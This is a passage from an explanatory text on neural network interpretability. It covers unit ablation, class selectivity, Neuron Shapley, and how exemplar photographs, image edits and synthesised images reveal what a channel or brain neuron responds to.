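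The two groups hardly disagree about the data. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal reduced accuracy on the class it affected most. They trained a simple classifier to predict that class from a unit's selectivity for every class. The classifier was right for 38 per cent of units from networks it had not been trained on, compared with less than 1 per cent for guessing. This answers the objection for a researcher who wants to explain why a network labelled an image "bedroom", because the overall result did not test whether a unit matters to a particular class.

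How much a single unit matters to a class also depends on training. Zhou and colleagues applied dropout, which switches units off at random during training, to AlexNet's last convolutional layer. This greatly reduced the worst-class damage from removing units in that layer, but increased the damage from removing units in the layer before it. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations, also reduced the class information in single units, consistent with Morcos and colleagues' finding that it lowers selectivity.

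### Later work on selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that ablation can only show how removing a unit affects a network that learned to work with it, not whether the network needed selective units in the first place. So they added a term $-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}$ to the usual training loss, where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the network's channels. Since training minimises the loss, a negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it.

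Discouraging selectivity raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, by over 2 per cent. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 per cent. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. Selectivity also fell in combinations of units, so the networks had not merely moved it there from single units.

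This is good evidence that a network can classify well without class-selective units. It is weaker evidence about the bed unit, because a network that already has such a unit may rely on it even if another network could be trained to do without it. The need for selective units may also change during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that they are important for learning in the early passes through the data.

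Recent results for other kinds of selectivity are mixed. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a network with distinct clusters of units for faces, bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the top 10 per cent of face-selective units in its vision encoder reduced face identification almost to zero but had little effect on the other three categories. Suppressing the clusters for bodies, scenes or objects left face identification almost intact. This network is a favourable case, because face units in ordinary networks are not necessarily clustered.

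*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) reports the opposite for 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy corruption of images. Restoring those neurons did not improve the network's reconstruction of the image. Selectivity can therefore suggest which units to test, but their effect on the output still has to be measured by intervening on them.

### Twenty units for "ski resort"

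Accuracy on a class usually depends on several units. Zhou and colleagues removed units from AlexNet one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random sets of units made a negligible difference.

Bau and colleagues ran a more careful version of this test on a VGG-16 trained on the same scene classes. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone lowered accuracy on a class in the training pictures. Then they removed groups of units and measured accuracy on separate validation pictures. This guards against picking units that seem important only on the pictures used to pick them.

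The main example is "ski resort", for which the four most important units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table's middle column gives accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, in a balanced test where guessing scores 50 per cent. The last column gives accuracy at choosing among all 365 classes, where guessing scores 0.27 per cent.

| Units in the last convolutional layer | "Ski resort" against the rest (%) | All 365 classes (%) |
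|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| 4 most important removed | 64.0 | not reported |
| 20 most important removed | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Only those 20 kept | 77.7 | 2.1 |

The full network scores 31.4 points above chance on ski resorts. It loses more than half of this advantage when four units are removed, and nearly all of it when twenty are removed. With only those twenty units, the network keeps 88 per cent of the advantage but can do little else.

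The pattern held across the other classes. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 units instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

Removing the twenty units must also have hurt accuracy on other classes, because overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points and complete failure on ski resorts could account for at most 0.27. The units are therefore not specific to ski resorts, as one would expect of detectors of snow and trees. Bau and colleagues found that units that matter to many classes tend to match a nameable concept more closely than units that matter to one class or none.

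Evidence for the units' role also comes from adversarial attacks, which remove no units but change a picture imperceptibly so that the network mislabels it. When an attack made the network label a ski resort as a bedroom, the snow, mountain, house and tree units became less active, and units for beds, heads and sofas became active where there were no such objects. Across 1,000 attacked pictures, the units that changed most were those that ablation had identified as important to the original and the false class.

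### Neuron Shapley

Ranking units by removing them one at a time can misjudge units whose effects depend on each other. Suppose that channels A and B both detect beds, and the network recognises bedrooms as long as it has either. Removing only A or only B changes nothing, so both seem useless. If the network instead needs both, removing either one destroys the whole performance, so each seems responsible for all of it.

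Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, deal with this by borrowing the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the winnings of a team among its players. Let $V(S)$ be the network's performance when only the units in the set $S$ are working. The value of unit $i$ among $n$ units is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

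where $N$ is the set of all units. The numerator is the unit's marginal contribution, the improvement when it joins the set $S$. The formula averages this over all sets of the same size, then over all sizes. If A and B are duplicates, A adds 1 when it joins the empty set and 0 when it joins B, so its value is ½. If the network needs both, A adds 0 to the empty set and 1 to B, and its value is again ½. In both cases the credits add up to the total performance of 1.

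The Shapley value is the only way to divide the network's performance among its units that meets three conditions. A unit that never changes the performance gets zero credit, two interchangeable units get equal credit, and if a performance measure is the sum of two others, each unit's credit is the sum of its credits for those two.

Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, has 17,216 filters before its final layer, and no computer could try every subset of them. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by sampling:

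1. They put the filters in a random order, remove them one after another, and record how much the performance falls at each removal. A filter's average fall over many random orders approaches its Shapley value.
2. Once so many filters have gone that the network no longer works, they stop measuring and count the remaining falls as zero. This cuts the computation roughly tenfold.
3. They use a bandit algorithm, named after the gambler's problem of finding the best of many slot machines without wasting coins on the others. Each filter has an estimate and a margin of error. To find the top 100, the algorithm continues to sample only those filters that might still lie on either side of 100th place. This saved roughly another factor of ten in their tests on a smaller network.

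Removing the 10 filters with the highest values cut the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 74 to 38 per cent. Removing the top 20 cut it to 8 per cent, and removing the top 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 filters chosen at random made no difference. When filters were ranked by conductance, the measure of credit flowing through a unit, reducing accuracy to chance took about twice as many removals.

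### Why the effects differ so much in size

Ghorbani and Zou disabled Inception-v3 by removing 20 filters, but when Bau and colleagues removed 20 units from VGG-16, overall accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. Bau and colleagues had chosen the units that mattered most to one class, whereas Ghorbani and Zou chose filters by their importance to accuracy over all classes. Their ranking therefore favours filters whose removal would do damage across classes.

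The studies also looked at different layers. Bau and colleagues studied units in the last convolutional layer, which respond to things like snow and beds that only some scenes contain. Ghorbani and Zou searched the whole network, and their top 100 filters are mostly in the early layers. Those filters detect simple properties, such as white areas or vertical stripes, that every later layer builds on. Morcos and colleagues had likewise found that ablations in early layers do more damage.

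When Ghorbani and Zou ranked filters for one class at a time, their results were much closer to those of Bau and colleagues. They first set aside the 20 per cent of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, then searched the rest. The filters that mattered to a class were more common in the deeper layers, and removing them left overall accuracy intact. For "carousel", removing the top 10 filters reduced class accuracy to 20 per cent, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8 per cent. With filters ranked by conductance, the figures were 64 and 40 per cent.

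Ghorbani and Zou also ranked the filters by how much they helped an adversarial attack succeed, and this ranking had a correlation of only 0.3 with the ranking for ordinary accuracy.

Researchers still use the estimator. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang, 2026) applies it to a ResNet-18 that learns a series of tasks, and freezes the highest-ranked filters after each task so that later training cannot overwrite them. On ImageNet, the method beat the next-best method of its kind by 2.88 per cent in one setting and 6.46 per cent in another. These results support using the ranking as a guide to which filters a task needs, but they don't test whether those filters explain any particular decision.

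### What to put in the unit's place

Setting a unit to zero may put the network in a state that no real image would produce. If a unit's activation varies between 9 and 11, for example, zero is a value that the later layers never received in training, and the damage may come as much from this unfamiliar input as from the loss of information. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models, points out that setting the unit to its average removes only its variation between inputs. Attribution patching estimates the effect of this change.

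For this reason, when Ghorbani and Zou "zero out" a filter, they actually fix it at its mean output over a set of pictures. But when Morcos and colleagues compared the two replacements on their CIFAR-10 network, the mean did significantly more damage than zero. This may be because many channels in a ReLU network are inactive on most pictures, so the later layers are used to receiving zero from them rather than a constant positive signal. If so, the replacement value may have caused part of the collapse of Inception-v3.

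The 20 random filters are only a partial control for this. Most filters are in the later layers, so a random sample contains few of the early ones that dominate the ranking. Random filters from the same layers as the selected ones would make a fairer comparison.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which also concerns language models, lists other replacements: resampling, which substitutes the unit's activation on a different input, and optimal ablation, which substitutes the constant that does the least harm. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), results can depend on the replacement value, the performance measure, and the inputs used to compute the average.

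None of these choices guarantees that the network stays in a natural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push a network's activations into unusual combinations, which may never occur naturally even if each activation is normal by itself. The paper shows that this can be harmless or can seriously distort the conclusion, depending on how the later layers respond.

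### Units that hide or change one another's effects

Changing the replacement value does little to solve the problem of duplicates. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup components in GPT-2 small, a language model, meaning attention heads that take over when others fail. The paper scores each method by how well the method separates backups from other heads, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing heads one at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75 under four replacement rules. Ranking heads by their effect when other heads are already off scored between 0.94 and 0.97. The test covers one task in one language model, but convolutional networks have redundancy too. When Ghorbani and Zou trained a face classifier with dropout, removing its 30 most valuable filters still disabled it, but it withstood the removal of valuable filters better than a classifier trained without dropout,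 presumably because dropout encourages duplication.

A unit's effect can also depend on the activity of other units. In a network that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues forced 20 units associated with doors to a high activation at a chosen spot. This produced a door on a wall, especially over an existing window, in a size and style that suited the building. It almost never produced one in the sky or on a tree.

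The Shapley value accounts for such interactions by averaging over subsets, but it reduces them to one number per unit. Two duplicate channels receive equal credit, so a researcher who keeps only the few highest-scoring channels may keep both and miss a third that does something else. Choosing the set as a whole might seem better.

### Choosing the units together

One way to select units is to look for the smallest set that still produces the original output for a given picture. Earlier researchers applied this pruning objective to VGG-16 and found that about 87 per cent of the network was not needed to produce a given prediction. They called the rest the critical path.

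*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) shows that the units selected by pruning may have had nothing to do with the original decision. For example, suppose the class score is $2A + C$, where $C = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - 3A)$, and $A$ is 1 on the picture. Then $C$ is 0 and the score is 2, all of it from $A$. If we remove $A$, $C$ rises to 2 and the score is still 2, so ablating $A$ by itself would suggest that $A$ does nothing. Pruning could also meet its objective by keeping only $C$, which was inactive on the picture.

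To see how far this can go, Khakzar and colleagues designed an algorithm to find bad solutions. It repeatedly removes the active neuron with the smallest contribution and never removes an inactive one. They ran it on 1,000 ImageNet pictures until 10 per cent of VGG-16's neurons remained, and about 69 per cent of those had been inactive at the start. Because the algorithm was designed to find bad solutions, this result shows what the objective permits, not what usually happens. With an existing pruning method, which learns a gate for each neuron, the share was about 8 per cent when the gates started fully open and higher when they started at random values.

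They instead select units from the whole network by how much each contributes to the output on the unaltered picture. They measure contribution by either the size of gradient times activation or integrated gradients from a baseline of zero activation. Both give an inactive unit a score of zero, so it can't be selected. In the example, gradient times activation gives A a score of 2 and C a score of 0. On a photograph of a bird, the unit with the highest contribution in the last convolutional layer responded to birds' eyes, while the deliberately bad algorithm selected one unrelated to the picture.

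The rule that an inactive unit contributes nothing assumes that zero activation means no evidence. This is reasonable for ReLU networks, but other baselines are possible. Attribution patching, for example, measures a unit's activation relative to its average, so it can give an inactive unit a nonzero score.

The problem that Khakzar and colleagues describe does not affect the twenty ski-resort units. Channels in the same convolutional layer of VGG-16 do not feed one another, so removing the other 492 leaves the activations of the twenty unchanged. If a set spans several layers, pruning can change the activations of the surviving units, so researchers should check that each one was active on the original picture.

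## Why can a single image not show what a unit responds to?

Ablation can establish that a channel contributed to a decision, but not what the channel detects. The activation map shows where the channel was active in the picture that the network classified, but one picture usually fits several descriptions of the channel equally well.

A unit is a function that takes an image and returns a number, so a single image shows its value at only one input. Saying that a unit "responds to wheels" means that it is active on images with wheels and inactive on images without them. A photograph of a wheel also shows a colour, a texture, a vehicle and a road, any of which could have produced the activation.

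### A worked example

A hypothetical unit has an activation of 8.0 on a photograph of a red car. The candidate descriptions "red", "wheel" and "car" all predict a high activation here, so the photograph gives no reason to prefer one of them. The table shows what each description predicts for four more pictures, and the unit's activations on them.

| Further picture | "Red" | "Wheel" | "Car" | Activation | Eliminated |
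|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple | high | low | low | 0.3 | "red" |
| Blue car | low | high | high | 7.6 | "red" |
| Black bicycle | low | high | low | 7.9 | "red", "car" |
| White car, wheels buried in snow | low | low | high | 0.4 | "car" |

"Wheel" is the only explanation left. The bicycle image alone would have been enough to show this, because only "wheel" predicts a high activation there. More images of red cars, however many, would not have ruled out any of the explanations.

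Another unit might also give 8.0 on the red car, but 7.5 on the apple, 7.7 on the blue car, 7.8 on the bicycle and 0.2 on the car in the snow. "Red" fails on the blue car and the bicycle, "wheel" fails on the apple, and "car" fails on the apple, the bicycle and the car in the snow. "Red things and wheels" fits all five values, so "red" and "wheel" are each half of the answer. The original photograph contained both, so it could not show that the unit responds to two different things. Researchers call a unit that responds to unrelated things polysemantic.

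Even five pictures do not settle what a unit responds to. Three yes-or-no properties give $2^3 = 8$ kinds of picture, and a unit that is either on or off could respond to them in $2^8 = 256$ ways. Testing each new kind of picture halves the number of ways that remain possible, so the red car leaves 128 and the four further pictures leave 8. "Wheel" is the simplest of these, but the eight also include "wheel, except on a red bicycle". Twenty properties would give over a million kinds of picture. Nobody can test them all, so researchers have to assume that a simple description is more likely to be right than one with arbitrary exceptions.

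### A heatmap narrows the place

A heatmap of the first unit on the red car might highlight the front wheel. That counts against "red", because a unit that responded to red would probably have been active across the bodywork. But the unit could still be responding to the dark ring, the bright hub, the spokes or the shadow on the road. It may also depend on things outside the highlighted area. In a late layer, its receptive field can cover most of the picture, so it might respond to a wheel only when there is a car above it.

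A single image region can have several properties that a network might use. In an example from Achtibat and colleagues, a network placed three portraits in the age groups 3 to 7, 25 to 32, and 60 and over. All three attribution maps marked the area around the eyes, so anyone who had seen only the maps would have given the same explanation, "the eyes", for three different predictions. To find out what the network had used there, the researchers looked at example pictures for the important channels. These suggested large irises and round eyes for the child, more visible eye-white and clearer eyebrows for the young adult, and wrinkles, pronounced tear sacs and a large, knobbly nose for the oldest person. These descriptions are the researchers' own interpretation, and the maps explain whole decisions rather than single units.

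In the same researchers' woodpecker example, the map highlighted the head, but the evidence about colour and shape again came mostly from other pictures. The example pictures for one channel, cropped to their relevant parts, were all red, and those for another showed only black or brown eyes. The eye channel's feature also occurs in pictures of cats and dogs, so "woodpecker's eye" would be too narrow a name. In the original photograph, the red channel was the second most relevant channel for a red stripe in the tail feathers, which counts against any description that ties it to the head.

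### Comparing images that share little else

A second picture is most useful when it activates the unit but otherwise has little in common with the first. Dhamdhere and colleagues used such pairs to recognise GoogLeNet filters for glare and for red regions. For each filter, they showed two photographs with different labels, scaling the brightness of every pixel by the credit that flowed from that pixel through the filter. In a single photograph, a bright patch might be glare, polished metal or part of the labelled object. If the filter also responds in a photograph with a different label, it is much less likely to be specific to the first object.

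Two photographs are a small sample, however, and both activate the filter. Pictures that activate a unit can rule out only descriptions that are too narrow. The red regions are consistent with "red" but also with "strong colour of any kind". To rule out the broader description, a researcher would need a bright blue picture that did not activate the filter.

Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, turned the comparison of two images into an algorithm. They studied neurons in the brains of macaques, in regions that respond mainly to pictures of bodies, and wanted to know why certain objects also excite them. The method has three steps:

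1. They model each recording site by feeding pictures of a computer-generated monkey into a ResNet-50 and learning a weight $w_i$ for each of the network's features, so that the weighted sum of feature activations predicts the recorded response.
2. For an object that excites the site, they find a body picture that is similar in the features that matter to this site.
3. They highlight the pixels in both pictures that drive the shared features.

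If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ on the object and $b_i$ on the body, its share of the highlighting is

$$\beta_i = \frac{(a_i w_i)(b_i w_i)}{\lVert a \odot w\rVert\,\lVert b \odot w\rVert}$$

where $a \odot w$ is the list of products $a_i w_i$, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, take the features "long", "grey" and "round", with weights of 2, 0 and 1. An object has activations of 3, 4 and 0, and a body has 2, 1 and 3. Multiplying by the weights gives 6, 0, 0 for the object and 4, 0, 3 for the body, with lengths of 6 and 5. The share for "long" is therefore $24/30 = 0.8$, and the other two features get zero. Both pictures are grey, but greyness does not affect the neuron. Roundness does affect it, but the object isn't round.

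The objects that excited body neurons had parts resembling limbs, tails, heads or torsos. The same object could excite one site through a part that resembled a leg and another through a part that resembled a torso. A single explanation of the object would have missed this difference. The models had learned only from monkey pictures, yet their predictions for objects correlated significantly with the recorded responses at about 94 per cent of sites in one region and 95 per cent in the other. This supports the idea that bodies and objects excite these neurons through some of the same features.

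The method displays only two pictures, but its weights come from 400 training pictures, and without them there would be no way to tell that greyness is irrelevant. For some strongly exciting objects, the method found no feature shared with any of the most exciting bodies. Lappe and colleagues suggest that the neuron may prefer something that the monkey pictures did not contain, or that the model did not capture what the neuron responds to. The method is not restricted to brains. They also tried it on six artificial neurons built from the ResNet's features, and it marked features common to the preferred category.

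### How much one image tells a person

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how much people learn about a GoogLeNet channel from a single photograph. Participants saw photographs that strongly activated a channel, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it. They were right 73 per cent of the time with one photograph (chance is 50 per cent), and 91 per cent of the time with nine strongly activating photographs and nine of the most weakly activating ones. Because the second condition changed both the number and the kind of photographs, the figures do not show how much each change contributed to the gain. But some participants said the weakly activating photographs were important to their decisions, which is to be expected if those photographs rule out descriptions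 that are too broad.

So one photograph is useful. But the 73 per cent figure probably overstates how well a photograph identifies what a channel detects, because one of the two new photographs came from the channel's strongest responses and the other from its weakest. A participant who wrongly believed that a wheel channel detected cars would still choose correctly between a car and a bowl of soup.

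### Editing the one image

A researcher who has only the picture of the red car can still test what the unit responds to by editing the picture. Suppose that painting the car blue leaves the invented wheel unit at 7.7, covering the wheels lowers it to 0.5, and pasting a wheel onto an empty lawn gives 7.4. These edits distinguish the candidates more clearly than four unrelated photographs could, because each one changes one thing and keeps nearly everything else the same.

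This is the best case for working from a single image, and it largely succeeds for the features in that image. But it does so by creating more images. The researcher has now observed the unit on four inputs and used the three new ones to eliminate possible explanations.

Editing can also mislead if a unit responds to two things in the picture. Painting the car blue barely changes the response of the unit that detects red things and wheels, because the wheels remain, and covering the wheels barely changes it because the car is still red. Each edit makes the property it removes look irrelevant, much as removing either of two duplicate channels makes both seem useless. Only making both edits at once reveals the two responses.

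Editing an image can add new features to it. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes how Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a picture and recorded how far the activations changed at each position. The network may react to the square's own edges and corners, and filling the covered area with random pixel values instead reduces that risk. Covering an area also removes its colour, shape and texture together, so the resulting heatmap can't separate their effects. Separating them requires edits that change one property and keep the others.

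More fundamentally, covering, recolouring or moving the parts of a car can't reveal a response to something that isn't in the photograph. If the wheel unit also responds to dogs' noses, none of these changes will show it. A researcher could paste in a nose, but would first have to suspect that the unit responds to noses.

Software can look for such additions automatically. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) presents a method that starts from a photograph $x_0$ and adjusts it to increase a unit's activation $u$, with a penalty for moving too far from the original:

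$$\max_x\; u(x) - \lambda\,\lVert h(x) - h(x_0)\rVert$$

Here $h$ gives the activations in an early layer of the network and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The edited picture drifts far from the photograph without a penalty and barely changes if the penalty is too large. With a moderate penalty, the method exaggerates details already in the photograph. For example, the network had labelled a barber's shop as a truck, and the exaggerated picture suggested that the network had responded to a wrinkled curtain as if it were the side of a truck.

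Editing a photograph to increase a unit's response can also add things that were never there. *Feature Accentuation* took a photograph of an iguana and increased the scores of the classes that the photograph suppressed most, including "school bus". The iguana acquired features of a school bus, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the original. A photograph that already matches the unit's preference may hardly change, so the amount of change does not measure how much of the feature was present. The paper proposes to show the edits only where an attribution map finds the feature in the original, and to set the scale of that map from a large collection of natural images, so the correction depends on more than the single image.

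There is some evidence that the edited pictures help people predict what activates a unit. Participants saw a photograph that activated a unit strongly but differed, by the network's own measure, from the photographs that activated it most. They then guessed which of two similar photographs would also activate the unit. They were right 50.3 per cent of the time with no explanation, 55.9 per cent with the unit's most activating photographs and 58.4 per cent with an edited picture. The paper reports a significant advantage for the edited pictures, but the standard errors are about 5 percentage points, twice the difference between the scores for the two kinds of explanation.

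### What one image does establish

The original photograph shows that the unit was active and roughly where, and an importance score shows how much the unit mattered to this decision. A single image can also prove a description of a unit wrong. If a unit is inactive on a red car, it does not respond to red things in general, even if many other red things activate it.

A single image becomes more informative once other images have shown what the unit can respond to. If a unit is known to detect red things and wheels, its activation map on a new image may show which of the two activated it. To work this out, a researcher needs both the map and the list of things that activate the unit.

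### When more photographs do not help

Even with many photographs, a researcher can tell which of two properties a unit responds to only if some of the photographs contain one property without the other. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski et al., 2021) gives the example of dogs' eyes and dogs' faces, which are hard to tell apart in natural images because the eyes usually appear in the faces. Suppose that a collection has 1,000 pictures of dogs' faces and the eyes are visible in 995. "Dog's eye" and "dog's face" make the same prediction for those 995, so only the other five can help the researcher choose between them. If the researcher looks only at the pictures that activate the unit most, all five may be missing. More photographs of sports cars would likewise not have shown whether the channel that Leino and colleagues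 studied responds to roofs or to smooth curves in general.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people who have seen several strongly activating photographs know which part of a picture matters. They made two versions of a photograph by covering different parts with a plain square. One position lowered a GoogLeNet channel's activation as much as possible, and the other lowered it as little as possible. Participants had to pick the version that activated the channel more. They were right about 60 per cent of the time without any example pictures, and still below 70 per cent with nine natural photographs as examples. Always picking the version that left the main object uncovered would have been right about 63 per cent of the time.

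The task is harder than choosing between unrelated photographs, because both versions come from the same picture, and for some channels the two squares made little difference to the activation. Even so, a person can look at nine photographs that activate a channel and still be unsure which part of them activates it. Covering only the eyes in a picture of a dog's face, or pasting the eyes onto a plain background, would create combinations that the collection rarely contains.

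## Which images reveal what a unit responds to?

To find out what a unit responds to, a researcher needs several images that activate it but differ in other ways. Researchers call the images they choose to represent a unit its exemplars. The simplest way to find them is to run a collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. Researchers can also synthesise an image from scratch that activates the unit. A newer method keeps the photographs in which the unit contributed most to a chosen output, which often differ from those that activate it most.

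### Searching a collection of photographs

The researcher records one number for the unit on every picture in a probing dataset, sorts the pictures by that number and keeps the top few. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) showed a panel of nine such pictures for each channel. Beside each picture they put an image made by projecting the channel's activation back to the pixels. In one panel, the photographs seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the channel was responding to grass in the background.

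A channel has one activation per position, so the ranking of images depends on how the researcher combines those activations into one number. Suppose a channel has an activation of 1 at all 196 positions on a photograph of a brick wall. On a portrait, it has an activation of 20 at the four positions that cover a bow tie, and 0 elsewhere. Ranking by the sum puts the wall first, by 196 to 80, and ranking by the maximum puts the portrait first, by 20 to 1. The sum favours textures and repeated objects, while the maximum favours small things that activate the channel strongly.

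Achtibat and colleagues found that choosing between the maximum and the sum can change what a channel appears to detect. For one channel of a VGG-16, the maximum selected pictures of bow ties and neckties, while the sum selected mostly round shapes and orange colours. For another, the sum selected maritime scenes and the maximum selected mostly dogs' legs with long fur. A researcher who doesn't yet know what the channel detects can't tell which summary suits it, so both are worth looking at.

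Whole photographs also contain much that is irrelevant to the unit. The usual remedy is to crop the picture to the receptive field of the position with the highest activation. In late layers this removes little, because the receptive field covers most of the picture. Achtibat and colleagues therefore compute a heatmap of the pixels that drove the unit, smooth it, and black out the parts of the picture where the heatmap falls below a threshold, such as 40 per cent of its peak.

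Crops and heatmaps can correct a wrong first impression. The exemplars for one channel included a bird with a vivid red spot on its head and a drill giving off a blue spark, and the researchers admit that these details distracted them. The crops and heatmaps highlighted the stripes on the bird's breast and hair-like sparks beside the drill. For another channel, a field of flowers had ranked highly only because of some red and orange pots near a corner.

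Masking can hide context that a unit depends on, though. If a unit responds to a wheel only when there is a car above it, a mask that keeps the wheel and hides the car will make the unit look like a plain wheel detector. A researcher can check for this by running the masked image through the network and seeing whether the unit still activates.

### When the collection lacks the right picture

A search can return only pictures in the collection. If a unit responds most to piano keys and the collection has no pianos, the top exemplars will be the nearest substitutes, perhaps zebra crossings or striped shirts, and nothing in the panel will show that a better match is missing.

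Achtibat and colleagues ran into this problem with a ResNet-34 trained to tell bird species apart. They drew the exemplars from the same dataset of birds, and several channels had no clear theme. One seemed to respond to grey birds but perhaps also to straight lines, since many of its exemplars had long, straight beaks. Pictures of grey stones and telephone wires might have settled the question. The researchers suspect that the themes were unclear because the dataset lacked variety, and they suggest adding pictures from other sources.

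Size matters as well as variety. If a unit's preferred kind of picture makes up a fraction $p$ of all pictures, a random collection of $n$ pictures contains at least one with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a kind of image occurs once in 10,000 pictures, a collection of 1,000 has less than a 10 per cent chance of containing one. A collection of 50,000 will contain about five, too few to fill a panel of nine, and one of 1.2 million will contain about 120.

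In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) argue that small picture sets may have made single neurons in the brain look less interpretable than they are. Traditional experiments test a neuron with hundreds or thousands of pictures, so they may miss the ones it responds to most strongly. To search more widely, the researchers used "digital twins", artificial networks trained to predict how individual neurons in macaque monkeys respond to a picture. They had twins for 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate area.

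For each neuron, they equalised the contrast of 1.2 million ImageNet photographs within the neuron's receptive field, so that a photograph could not rank highly just for having strong contrast. They then ran the photographs through the twin and kept the 15 with the highest predicted responses. For neurons active enough at rest for suppression to be visible, they also kept the 15 with the lowest predicted responses. The photographs in each set tended to resemble one another. One V4 neuron's top photographs shared a prominent, high-contrast shape like an eye.

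To test whether these sets had captured the neuron's preference, Lad and colleagues had a language model describe what the pictures shared and an image generator make new pictures from the description. They then adjusted the position, size and angle of each new picture to suit the neuron. For 96.1 per cent of V4 neurons, the best new picture produced a predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural images. Random photographs with the same adjustments passed that threshold for 8.8 per cent. For V1 neurons, the figures were 96.1 and 8.1 per cent.

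Pictures made from the low-response sets worked equally well in V4, where they brought 97.6 per cent of the eligible neurons below the 5th percentile. In V1 they did so for only 56.6 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for random photographs. The researchers suggest that words may be too coarse to describe V1 features such as an exact angle or stripe width, or that one description may be too narrow to cover the many things that suppress a V1 neuron.

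This is good evidence that many of these neurons have a preference that people can recognise, but only indirect evidence about the size of the picture set. The experiment doesn't compare exemplars from 1,000 pictures with exemplars from 1.2 million, so the evidence that size matters comes from earlier studies. The researchers also excluded neurons whose responses the twins predicted poorly, which left 84 per cent of the recorded neurons in V1 but only 52 per cent in V4. The excluded neurons may well be harder to interpret.

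Lad and colleagues also tested the new pictures only on the twins, not on a monkey. They point out that the twins, the language model and the image generator were all developed on pictures much like ImageNet's, so their outputs may match in ways that a living neuron's responses would not. The poor results for random ImageNet photographs suggest that this similarity can't explain the whole effect.

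### Synthesising an image

A synthetic image does not have to resemble anything in a collection. The aim is to find the picture $x$ that gives the highest activation $a(x)$, where $a$ is often the channel's average over all positions. Starting from random noise, a program computes how each pixel value affects the activation and moves every value a little in the direction that raises it:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\bigg|_{x_t}$$

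Here $\eta$ sets the step size. The program repeats the step until the activation stops rising or a set number of steps has passed. This method is called gradient ascent.

On its own, the procedure tends to produce an image that looks like noise. A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 values. If raising each value by 1 adds only 0.001 to the activation, raising all of them adds about 150, although a person would barely notice the change. Many tiny adjustments can therefore activate the unit more strongly than a recognisable object does, a weakness that adversarial attacks also exploit.

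Researchers prevent this by regularisation, which steers the search towards pictures that people can read. One way is to subtract a penalty:

$$\max_x\; a(x) - \lambda\,\Omega(x)$$

The function $\Omega$ might measure how much neighbouring pixels differ, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Another way is to shift, turn or resize the picture slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. A third is to learn from real photographs what pictures usually look like and keep the search close to that.

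All of these methods build in assumptions about what a picture should look like. Borowski and colleagues ask whether the attractive images still accurately show what the network is selective for. A smooth outline may appear because the unit responds to it, or because the penalty removed everything rough. Running the search with different regularisers helps to tell which, since a detail that appears every time is more likely to come from the unit.

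A single search also tends to find a single kind of preferred input. If a unit responds to both cat faces and cars, one run may end at a cat and give no hint of the cars. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, in *Feature Visualization*, synthesised several pictures together and rewarded them for being different:

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\; \sum_i a(x_i) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \cos\big(g(x_i),\, g(x_j)\big)$$

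Here $g(x)$ is a list of numbers that describes the picture's style by recording which channels of a layer are active together. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common, so near-copies lower the total. For one GoogLeNet unit, adding this term produced pictures of two kinds of animal face and of car bodies. But Olah and his co-authors acknowledged that the pressure to differ can add features that the unit doesn't respond to. An unexpected object in one of these pictures is therefore only weak evidence that the unit responds to that object, until someone tests the unit on photographs of it.

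### Which exemplars help people more?

In theory, synthetic images should work better than photographs, because they contain only what raises the unit's activation. Borowski and colleagues compared the two as reference images in their task, where people choose which of two new photographs activates a GoogLeNet channel. The table gives the percentage of correct choices (chance is 50%). "Strong" and "weak" describe how much the reference images activate the channel.

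| Reference images | Participants | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak | 10 | 92 | 82 |
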